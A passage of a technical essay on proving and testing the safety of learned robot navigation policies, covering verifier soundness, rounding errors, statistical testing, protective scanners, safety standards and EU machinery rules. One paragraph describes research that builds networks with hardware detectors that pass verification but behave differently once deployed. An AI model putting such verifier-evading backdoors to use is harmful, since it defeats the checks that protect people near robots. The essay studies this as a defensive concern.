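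In 100 runs with 90 states each, TD3's score would mean 144 failed states and RCPO's would mean 234. TD3's failures may cluster in the runs that crashed, while RCPO's may be spread over many runs in which the robot passed close to an obstacle without hitting it. The last column of the table suggests this. In successful runs the two methods score nearly the same, at 98.9% and 98.5%, but in colliding runs TD3 does clearly worse.

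The test also measures something different from whether the robot collides. A state can fail even when the robot's actual action was harmless, because one of the other eight combinations would have come too close. The test covers only the time until the next decision, so a robot already moving too fast to stop can still pass. He and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers only the bounds on the actions, and that the rest is a sampled test, not a proof of closed-loop safety.

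The bound of 0.01 is weakly justified. He and colleagues chose it to match the noise that TD3 uses in training, but TD3 adds that noise to actions, so it isn't evidence of a laser's accuracy. The verification also holds constant one of the policy's inputs, a safety budget that starts each journey at a fixed value. In training, the budget is divided by 0.99 at every step, so after 90 steps without any cost it is about two and a half times its initial value. If the robot updates the budget the same way while driving, POLAR's bounds apply to a different input from the one the policy receives.

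In 500 trials on a Clearpath Jackal, a different robot from the simulated one, the collision rate rose to 8.0%, from 1.7% in simulation. The share of safe states was almost unchanged, at 99.2%. He et al. take this as evidence that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world, but it is at least as strong evidence that the measure doesn't capture whatever causes the collisions. It is uncertain how much of the increase came from moving to the real world, because the 1.7% could be a single collision in 60 simulated runs, in which case the true simulated rate could have been as high as 9%.

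### A robot that moves differently from its model

He and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance to delays between a command and the movement. No bound on the network's outputs covers these delays, because they occur after the network has produced those outputs.

The braking robot from the section on journeys needs 1.2 m to stop from 1 m/s if it brakes at 0.5 m/s² and reacts within 0.2 s. If its brakes have worn down to 0.4 m/s², a robot that obeys the verified rule can hit the wall at 0.45 m/s. A load that adds a quarter to its weight has the same effect if the braking force stays the same. With good brakes, an additional delay of 0.1 s leads to an impact at 0.32 m/s. Using the worse values for both braking and delay in the proof prevents these collisions, but increases the required distance to 1.55 m.

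The TurtleBot's properties depend on exact movements too. Suppose its front beam reads 19 cm, just outside the range covered by the forward-collision property. If a sloping floor makes a forward step 6 cm instead of 5, the robot ends up 13 cm from the obstacle, which is closer than its body permits. The loop queries require turns of exactly 30°. On a carpet that shortens each turn to 28°, twelve turns make 336° instead of a full 360°, the readings no longer shift by one place, and the queries' answers don't apply.

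The car's motion is easier to model than its laser readings. The proof for the racing car leaves out sideways slip, and Ivanov and colleagues checked that this made no significant difference at low speed. They say that established methods can give worst-case error bounds for the motion model, but that the laser model remains a major source of uncertainty because nobody knows in advance how reflective the surfaces are.

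A *robust* barrier function carries such error bounds in its condition. Long, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*, train small networks on laser data, while the robot drives, to estimate the distance to each obstacle. Let $\hat d$ be the estimate, wrong by at most $e_d$, and let its gradient be wrong by at most $e_g$. For a robot whose command $u$ is simply its velocity, the condition becomes

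$$\nabla \hat d \cdot u - e_g\,\|u\| \ \ge\ -\alpha\,(\hat d - e_d).$$

The left-hand side is the lowest possible rate of change of the true distance, which for an approaching robot means the fastest possible approach. The right-hand side uses the shortest distance that the estimate allows. The resulting optimisation is slightly harder than the usual one, but a computer can still solve it efficiently.

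With $\alpha = 1$ per second, an estimated distance of 50 cm and no errors, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. If the estimate can be off by 5 cm and the gradient by 0.1, the limit falls to 0.41 m/s, and the robot stops when the estimate reaches 5 cm.

If the bound of 5 cm is wrong and the estimate is actually 7 cm too high, the robot nudges the obstacle at just under 2 cm/s. With an error of 20 cm, it hits at 14 cm/s. If the estimate near a glass door is 3 m, the condition permits a speed of 2.7 m/s. Exceeding the bound slightly does little damage, but a lost echo exceeds it by metres. No useful bound is wide enough to cover that, since even a bound of 45 cm would keep the robot out of an 80 cm doorway.

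Long and colleagues' networks also retain the shape of surfaces that the laser detected earlier, because they are trained partly on their own previous estimates. This should help where an echo is missing only occasionally. It would help less among people, since the network may retain the shape of someone who has already left.

### The arithmetic on the robot

Verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a robot's processor calculates with a limited number of digits. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, because the processor can't represent $2^{53} + 1$ and rounds the 1 away, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The result can also depend on the number format. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

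Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. One input can produce several outputs because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, and they argue that practical soundness is considerably harder to compute. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because the network on the robot doesn't use exact arithmetic.

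Szász and colleagues also show that a sum like the ones above can detect which processor a network is running on. They built networks with such detectors that behave well in the verifier's analysis and differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An earlier attack, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), had shown that two verifiers were unsound, but Szász and colleagues point out that it works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

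Someone has to build such a network on purpose and know the target hardware. For an engineer who trained the policy personally, ordinary rounding is the more relevant problem, and a margin can account for it. If a unit adds 16 terms whose absolute values total 100, the rounding error in single precision stays below about 0.0001, whatever the order of addition. The engineer can track this error through the TurtleBot's three layers of weights, then prove that the right action wins by more than the total error. This margin makes the requirement stricter, unlike the one in the TurtleBot study, which excused small violations.

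For a network from an outside supplier, Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative. It represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit and has a bounded rounding error. Adding these numbers in any order also gives the same total, as long as they don't become too large for the processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent attempt to certify networks as processors actually run them.

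Much simpler software errors can also make a correct proof fail to describe the robot. If the laser's driver numbers the beams from right to left but the policy reads them from left to right, the policy steers into the obstacles it should avoid, even though the network is exactly the one the verifier examined. Replaying a few recorded scenes with known answers on the finished robot would reveal the error.

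### Harms that no property mentions

A TurtleBot stuck turning on the spot in front of an emergency exit would violate no collision property, because it touches nothing. A larger robot parked there would also satisfy passive safety, because it is at rest.

The TurtleBot's nine inputs contain distances and the direction of the target, so a doorway with an exit sign gives the same readings as any other doorway. No additional query about the policy can therefore verify a rule that applies only to doorways with exit signs. Enforcing such a rule requires adding something to the system, such as a map of forbidden places and a way for the robot to determine its location.

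Engineers can at least state such requirements precisely. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the aim of formal methods, a system that behaves "as desired", is ambiguous until somebody specifies it, and they describe *temporal logic*, a notation for requirements that extend over time. If $E$ means "the robot is in an exit", then

$$\Box\,\big(E \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\neg E\big)$$

means that whenever the robot is in an exit, it is out of it again at some moment within the next ten seconds. The box stands for "always" and the diamond for "at some time within the interval".

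Writing a requirement in precise notation can introduce mistakes. One survey gives the example of a robot that must never enter an occupied conference room, and writes the rule as $\Box\,C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C$. By the usual convention, the box applies only to the symbol directly after it, so the formula means that if the room is occupied at all times, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot could enter during a meeting five minutes later and still satisfy this formula. The intended version is $\Box\,(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C)$. The mistake is harmless in the survey because the surrounding text makes the meaning clear, but a verifier works from the formula.

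Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, writes in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The quotation includes no figures, and she was writing about software in general, not learned policies, which add failures of their own. Still, the network does not break its specification in either the glass door or the emergency exit example.

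### Is every proof only about a model?

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officers held back because the system was new, tensions were low and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the station's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

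Smith's argument starts from the fact that people write programs based on a model of the problem, and every model must leave things out to be useful. For example, traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal rely on a model of traffic that largely ignores cyclists, so cyclists are left waiting. A proof of correctness shows that a program matches a description written in terms of the model, but the machine acts in the world, including the parts the model omits. Smith finds that there is no theory of how models relate to the world, and concludes that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its makers intend.

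In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) replies that almost everyone who works on verification accepts this conclusion and that it's less damaging than it sounds. He asks whether you would sleep more easily if somebody could really prove all those systems correct, and answers, "I sure would." Abstraction also doesn't always distort its subject. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl leaves out their colour but still states an exact fact about the bowl.

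Ladkin's main proposal is to write specifications as conditionals, which state that the system satisfies some property if the operators do what their manual requires and the hardware works. Such a conditional can be fully proved even though operators make mistakes and hardware breaks. Ensuring that the "if" part is always true may be hard, but he regards that as separate from the rigour of the proof. Ivanov and colleagues' result for the racing car has this form. They proved that the car keeps its distance if the laser behaves like their model, and none of the crashes refutes that.

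The two agree more than their tone suggests. Ladkin also sees the requirements as the weak point, and he says nobody can verify them the way one verifies a program. His conditional adds a list of statements that people can check one by one. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defends proofs about models on similar grounds, since models make predictions that we can compare with what happens. Newton's laws are wrong in detail but were accurate enough for a moon landing. Paulson concedes that no amount of past agreement with observation guarantees that a model will hold tomorrow.

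Smith's argument still applies to assumptions that nobody has written down. The engineers in Greenland would have had to list the assumption that only missiles send back signals like these, and if they had thought of it, they would probably have thought of the moon. Listing assumptions methodically reduces the risk of missing one. Rushby, in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, goes through the hazards to formal verification, considers how to counter each, and suggests how an assessor could use the result to estimate the probability that the software is free of faults.

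Engineers can also measure how well a model's results carry over to the real world, even without a theory of why they do. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, prove that a drone with a camera flies safely through a scene made of about a hundred coloured triangles. They divide the scene into regions within which the camera takes exactly the same picture, so the network must give the same command throughout each region. The proof is exact, but it is about a computer-drawn scene. To justify studying such scenes, they cite an experiment by Fremont and colleagues, in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track, and 62.5% of the unsafe ones were also unsafe there. These percentages could come from as few as 15 safe and 8 unsafe cases.

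### Watching the assumptions while the robot drives

Smith himself notes that a machine can learn from acting how good its model is, for instance when a robot arm feels whether it has gripped the part it reached for. This requires suitable sensors, and mistakes small enough to recover from. A navigating robot could monitor most of the assumptions in this section:

| Assumption | Possible monitor | What the monitor misses |
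|---|---|---|
| every obstacle returns an echo | compare the laser with ultrasound | obstacles that neither sensor detects |
| the brakes reach the assumed power | measure the deceleration at every stop | damage since the last stop |
| the robot reacts in time | measure the time from each scan to the first movement | a delay that occurs for the first time in an emergency |
| people stay below the assumed speed | track moving objects | somebody who comes round a corner at a run |
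| the processor computes the verified scores | recompute some decisions with exact arithmetic | errors in the decisions it didn't recompute |

Each of these monitors checks for one expected fault. A robot can also detect faults that nobody listed in advance, by comparing its predictions with what happens. After it moves 5 cm towards a wall, the front reading should be 5 cm shorter. If it isn't, the cause could be wheel slip, too heavy a load, a failed laser or a person mistaken for a wall, and the robot can stop without knowing which. The same comparison would have detected the fault when the racing car's walls vanished from one scan to the next. It would not detect the glass door, because the front beam reads 1 both before and after the step.

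## What further evidence does a deployed robot need?

Monitors and proofs both depend on someone having thought of the right premises. Trial runs can reveal problems nobody thought of, because the finished robot encounters whatever glass, slopes and delays the building contains. But a run without a collision only shows that the robot didn't collide that time, and it takes surprisingly many collision-free runs to support a claim about the next thousand.

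### What clean runs prove

Suppose a robot collides with probability $p$ on each run. It then completes $n$ independent runs without a collision with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
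|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

After $n$ runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ for more than about 30 runs. Marzari and colleagues report ten collision-free runs for their real TurtleBot with a barrier. That result is compatible with a collision rate as high as 25.9%, slightly more than the 24.9% they measured without the barrier.

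One collision in 100,000 trips is a modest target, since a fleet of 100 robots that each make 50 trips a day would still have a collision about every 20 days. Testing whether robots meet it requires 300,000 trips without a collision. At two minutes each, these trips take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of driving day and night. A single collision during the test raises the number of trips needed to about 474,000.

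The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the robot will later work under the same conditions, and that nobody changes the policy. Runs can easily be dependent, because a deterministic policy does nearly the same thing each time it starts from the same spot in the same room. If an engineer drives ten runs in each of ten rooms, and whether the robot crashes depends only on the room, the 100 runs count as ten and the bound is 25.9% instead of 3.0%.

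A collision bound measured in one building may not hold in another. Suppose the robot completes its 100 runs in a building without glass doors and then moves to one where a tenth of all trips lead past such a door. If it hits the door on half of those trips, its collision rate is 5%. The bound of 3.0% was correct only for the first building. To bound the risk across buildings, the engineer has to test the robot in a random sample of them, and each building counts as one observation regardless of the number of runs. If the robot completes 100 runs without a collision in each of 20 randomly chosen buildings, then with 95% confidence at most 13.9% of such buildings would produce a collision within 100 runs.

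After retraining, the count of collision-free runs must start again from zero. Testing several versions and reporting only the one that passed is also misleading. A policy that collides in 10% of runs has a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a collision, but among ten such policies, the chance that at least one does so is 35%.

### Testing whole runs in a simulator

A simulator can complete thousands of runs in the time a robot needs for one. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine training and testing in a loop. They begin with a small region of starting states where a simple linear controller is provably stable if a linear model describes the machine. They train a network by changing its weights at random and moving them towards the changes that worked best. Then they draw new starting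 states and disturbances at random and simulate a complete run from each.

If a run breaks a safety limit or earns less than the minimum reward claimed for the policy, the program adds that run to the training set and resumes training. If no run fails, the region counts as verified. The program then extends the region along one axis and repeats the procedure, stopping when it can't extend the region along any axis.

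If a region passes the test, we can be 99% confident that at most 1% of runs from random starting states in it fail. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 459, since $0.99^{459}$ is just under 1%. Curcio and colleagues draw their samples one after another and don't report how many they drew. They tested the method on two machines, neither of which has to avoid obstacles.

| | Pole balanced on a cart | Quadrotor |
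|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 12 |
| Size of the verified region relative to the initial one | 6.14 times | 224.04 times |
| Simulated runs with a violation, new method | 0% | 0% |
| The same, four policies trained by reinforcement learning | 7–20% | 15–54% |

If the factors of 224 and 6 both compare volumes, the two regions grew by the same amount per dimension, about 57% on average. The claim is also weaker for the enlarged regions. In the initial region, the proof for the linear controller covers unlimited time, but only for the linear model. In the enlarged region, up to 1% of runs may fail, and the claim covers only the duration of the simulated run.

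Testing whole runs covers states that sampling single inputs rarely reaches. In twelve dimensions, the inner part of the region, half as wide in every direction, contains only 0.02% of the volume, so random starting states almost never lie there. But a successful run from the edge passes through the inner part, because the quadrotor's task is to reach the centre and hover.

The chance of at least one wrong result grows with the number of tests, as it does with the number of boxes in a map, and the program runs a new test after every retraining and every enlargement. If it tested 50 policies that were all slightly over the limit, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass. Curcio and colleagues state their guarantee for the final policy and describe no correction for the earlier attempts. Correcting for 50 attempts would less than double the number of runs each test needs,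 from 459 to 848.

The verified policies then controlled a real cart and a real quadrotor, in some tests with a powerful fan blowing at the machine. Without the fan, a policy trained with sensor and motor noise brought the cart to rest within 58 to 85 steps, or less than two seconds, while the linear controller took at least 953 steps. With the fan on, the linear controller failed to complete the quadrotor's course. The policy trained without noise was less reliable. In one fan test with the cart, it took all 1,000 steps to settle, while the linear controller took 118.

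These experiments measured how accurately and quickly the machines reached their targets, but did not include enough runs to bound how often a real machine fails. Curcio and colleagues leave a tighter link to real-world guarantees for future work. Their quadrotor policies from the first round of training had passed the statistical test for the initial region, but neither could complete a course in a second, more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. The result also suggests that a policy can pass in one simulator and crash in another, although the course may have taken the quadrotor outside the small verified region.

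### Using a few real runs to correct many simulated ones

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, separately for each state and command, with a stated confidence. An engineer can then design a controller for the model and treat the gap as a disturbance. But the bound is based on samples from the simulator, so it doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the robot.

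An engineer has to run the real robot to measure how much its success rate differs from the simulated one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) evaluates robot-arm policies by combining a few real runs with many simulated ones. In the simplest version, the engineer repeats each real run in the simulator and uses the average difference in outcomes to correct the simulated success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 situations tried both ways, it succeeds 48 times in the simulator and 45 times in reality. The correction is −6 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 91%.

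The better the simulator predicts real outcomes, the fewer real runs this method needs. It works well for estimating a success rate but helps little with rare collisions. Even if the robot and simulator agreed in all 50 situations, they could still disagree in up to 5.8% of cases, by the same formula as before. More simulated runs would not reduce this figure.

### Bounds for new environments and unpredictable people

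An engineer who has trained a policy in 1,000 simulated environments would like to know how it will do in the next one, without building another 1,000 for a test. A *PAC-Bayes bound* provides an answer from the training results. It applies to a policy whose weights the robot draws at random from a probability distribution. If costs lie between 0 and 1, a common form is

$$C_{\text{new}} \ \le\ C_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

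where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in the $N$ training environments, $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected cost in a new one, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. $K$ measures how far training has moved the distribution from one that the engineer fixed before seeing any data. The more closely a policy fits its training environments, the larger $K$ tends to be.

*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) applied such a bound to a small drone with a simulated depth sensor and guaranteed that it would cross at least 87.9% of new environments without a collision, on average, which means up to 12.1% could still end in one. With $N = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 1\%$ and $K = 0$, the second term alone is 6.6%, even for a policy that never collided in training. A test in 1,000 fresh environments with no collisions would put the collision rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the PAC-Bayes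 bound is mainly useful where fresh environments are hard to get.

Both methods require the new environment to come from the same source as the old ones. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) calls the statistical properties of the data-generating process central to a meaningful guarantee. If a robot was trained on random arrangements of cylinders, a real office does not come from the same process.

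*Conformal prediction* addresses a narrower question, such as how far off a prediction of a pedestrian's position may be. An engineer records the prediction error in 99 past encounters. If the next encounter is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when all the errors are sorted by size, so there is at least a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. The robot adds that recorded error to the distance it keeps from the pedestrian. The method works with any prediction model. According to *Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments Using Data-Driven Koopman Operators and Conformal Prediction* (2025), it assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the encounters does not affect their joint probability.

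The 95% probability is an average over everything that can vary. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) states that the probability covers both the recorded data and the new case. If nine in ten people walk and one in ten runs, a distance that is enough for 98.9% of the walkers but only 60% of the runners still meets the 95% guarantee.

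People also move differently when the robot changes its plan, so errors recorded under an old plan no longer give a valid distance. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses this by simulating how people would respond to each new plan and recomputing the distance. This replaces the assumption that people behave as they did before with the assumption that the simulated people behave like real ones.

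Most of these guarantees cover a single prediction. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) obtains one for a whole trip by recording only the first unsafe state in each run, so that each run counts once. This approach also needs a lot of data to guarantee that failures are rare. With the sorting method, a permitted error probability of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 recorded cases.

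### A stop that doesn't depend on the policy

Industrial vehicles have driven among workers for decades without a proof about their navigation software. They have a separate device that stops them. The simplest is a bumper that switches off the drive on contact, which is safe only if the vehicle moves slowly enough. SICK, which makes laser scanners, explains in *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* that a safety-rated scanner allows much higher speeds because it detects people well before contact.

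A technician sets the scanner's *protective field*, an area of floor in front of the vehicle. As soon as the scanner detects something in this field, it triggers the brakes, whatever the navigation software commands. Unlike a shield, the scanner doesn't evaluate the policy's action. A policy that steers the vehicle toward people causes many stops and delays, but it doesn't injure anyone as long as the stops work.

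The field has to be at least as long as the stopping distance. DGUV, the German social accident insurance organisation, warns that a scanner's distances contain a measuring error and that users must add the supplement specified by the manufacturer. With a supplement of 10 cm, the braking robot from the section on journeys, which reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 0.5 m/s², needs these fields:

| Speed | Length of the protective field |
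|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.30 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.21 m |

With a fixed field of 1.30 m, the vehicle could never approach a shelf to pick up a load. Scanners therefore switch between fields. The manufacturer Leuze offers a scanner with up to 100 fields, and in ELOKON's *Dynamic Forklift Speed Control System* the field depends on steering as well as speed. When the field depends on speed, the speed measurement becomes part of the safety function, because a vehicle that drives at 1 m/s with the field for 0.25 m/s will not stop in time.

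These fields are long enough only for a person who stands still. If a person walks towards the robot, passive safety requires a field more than three times as long at 1 m/s. Leuze refers to the standard EN ISO 13855 for safety distances that take a person's approach speed into account.

According to SICK, a safety function that includes such a scanner can reach at most *performance level* d, which the standard ISO 13849 defines as an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Confirming that rate by driving would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the components, the duplicated circuits and the faults that the device detects by testing itself. They can do this because a scanner's electronics fail in known ways. The figure covers only faults in the device, so it doesn't account for obstacles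 that a working scanner misses, such as a table top above the scanning plane.

A protective stop may also miss the same obstacles as the policy, such as glass doors, because Leuze's scanner both monitors the protective field and sends its measurements to the navigation software.

### Standards for driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), sets the safety requirements for driverless trucks in factories and warehouses. It is under revision, and the German standards body DIN published the draft as *Flurförderzeuge* (2026) on 26 June 2026. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the truck's control system must safely control speed, stability, load and steering, and that some of its functions depend on the brakes and the system that detects people.

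Process Online, an Australian trade publication, describes how a manufacturer applies the standard. The manufacturer starts from a list of hazards, selects a protective measure for each, looks up the minimum performance level the measure must reach, and tests the vehicle. The standard treats the vehicles and the facility as one system, so it also sets requirements for the company that uses the vehicle. Moving the vehicle to a new building therefore changes the system that was assessed, even if the vehicle stays the same.

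### When a learned component performs the safety function

If a vehicle has a protective stop, its policy is allowed to be as unpredictable as any other navigation software, but stricter rules apply if a neural network decides whether to brake for a person. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG. (Some older notices give 14 January.) A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess in every case. Two of them cover components and machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

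It is disputed whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks it does, because behaviour that evolved during training appears in operation. But in a passage quoted by the consultancy IBF Solutions, the regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of such behaviour. This wording fits a machine that changes after the sale better than one with fixed weights. If Intertek is right, even a network with fixed weights and a complete proof needs an independent assessment when it performs a safety function.

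Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation was published on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems would otherwise have applied directly to AI safety components in machinery. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

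Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change and describes a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, leaving no record of the cause. The article objects that machinery now has no equivalent AI-specific rules for two years. Keeping machinery under the AI Act would not have closed this gap sooner, because the amending act also postpones the AI Act's high-risk requirements for other products to 2 August 2028. The greater uncertainty is whether the Commission will finish its version for machinery on time and how much of the original protection it will contain.

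The amending act also clarifies that an AI system that only improves performance or convenience is not a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether a navigation policy qualifies seems to depend on the rest of the robot. Without a protective stop, a wrong action can injure somebody, so the policy would qualify. If the robot has a reliable stop, the manufacturer can argue that a wrong action only causes a delay, but that argument would not cover a truck that tips over because the policy steers too sharply.

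Standards so far give little guidance on how to show that a network is safe enough. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on functional safety and AI, describes the properties and risks of AI in safety functions and the available methods. IBF Solutions calls it the first basis for developing such functions, but it is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. It also covers the arrangement used in today's industrial vehicles, where a conventional safety function protects people from an AI-controlled machine.

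The safety functions that SICK, Leuze, ELOKON and TÜV Rheinland describe rely on scanners, brakes and speed control. None of them mentions a certified vehicle whose safety function relies on a verified neural policy, though one may exist.

### A safety case for one robot in one building

A *safety case* is a written argument that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place, with evidence for each claim. Imagine a delivery robot that uses the TurtleBot's policy in an office building at up to 0.5 m/s. Its manufacturer has added a safety-rated scanner and suitable brakes. The core of the case might look like this:

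| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| On every observation in the forward-collision box, the policy turns | UNSAT answer from a sound verifier, with a margin for rounding | any retraining |
| The robot stops before it touches a stationary object that the scanner detects | performance level of the stop, measured stopping distances | worn brakes, a heavier load, a steeper floor |
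| Brakes and sensors still work as they did in the tests | deceleration measured at every stop, laser compared with ultrasound | a fault that no monitor covers |
| In this building, at most 1% of trips end in a contact | 300 trips without a contact | a new policy, new furniture, another building |

The protective stop would also work with an unverified policy, so the verified input set adds less to safety than one might expect. Its main benefit is that the robot needs to stop less often. Engineers can check this by counting stops in ordinary operation, since stops are frequent and harmless enough.

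Invented numbers can illustrate which claim is weakest. Suppose the policy causes a protective stop on 1% of trips. The stop function fails dangerously once in a million hours, and staff test it after every ten hours of driving. It is then out of order for an average of 5 millionths of the time, so a needed stop fails on about one trip in 20 million. Now suppose that on one trip in 1,000 the robot drives into a glass panel that the scanner can't detect. These collisions are 20,000 times as frequent, and improving the policy's proof or the brakes would not prevent any of them. There is also a 74% chance that none of the 300 trips would reveal the problem. Putting film on the glass at the height of the laser would help more than another year of verification.

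Proof and trials can also support the same number. Rushby's suggestion that an assessor estimate the probability of fault-free software offers a way to combine them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that every proof and premise holds, so that the robot never touches a stationary object. In the remaining 10% of cases, it does so at an unknown rate $p$ per trip. After $n$ trips without a contact, the probability of one on the next trip is at most

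$$\frac{0.1 \times p\,(1-p)^n}{0.9}.$$

Whatever $p$ is, $p(1-p)^n$ can't exceed about $1/(2.72\,n)$, because a high rate would almost certainly have shown up in the trials. For 1,000 trips, the result is about 4 in 100,000. The trips alone give a 95% upper bound of 3 in 1,000. The two figures measure different things, but comparing them shows how much the proof could help. The benefit depends on the 90%, which is the assessor's judgement and has to cover the glass panels too.
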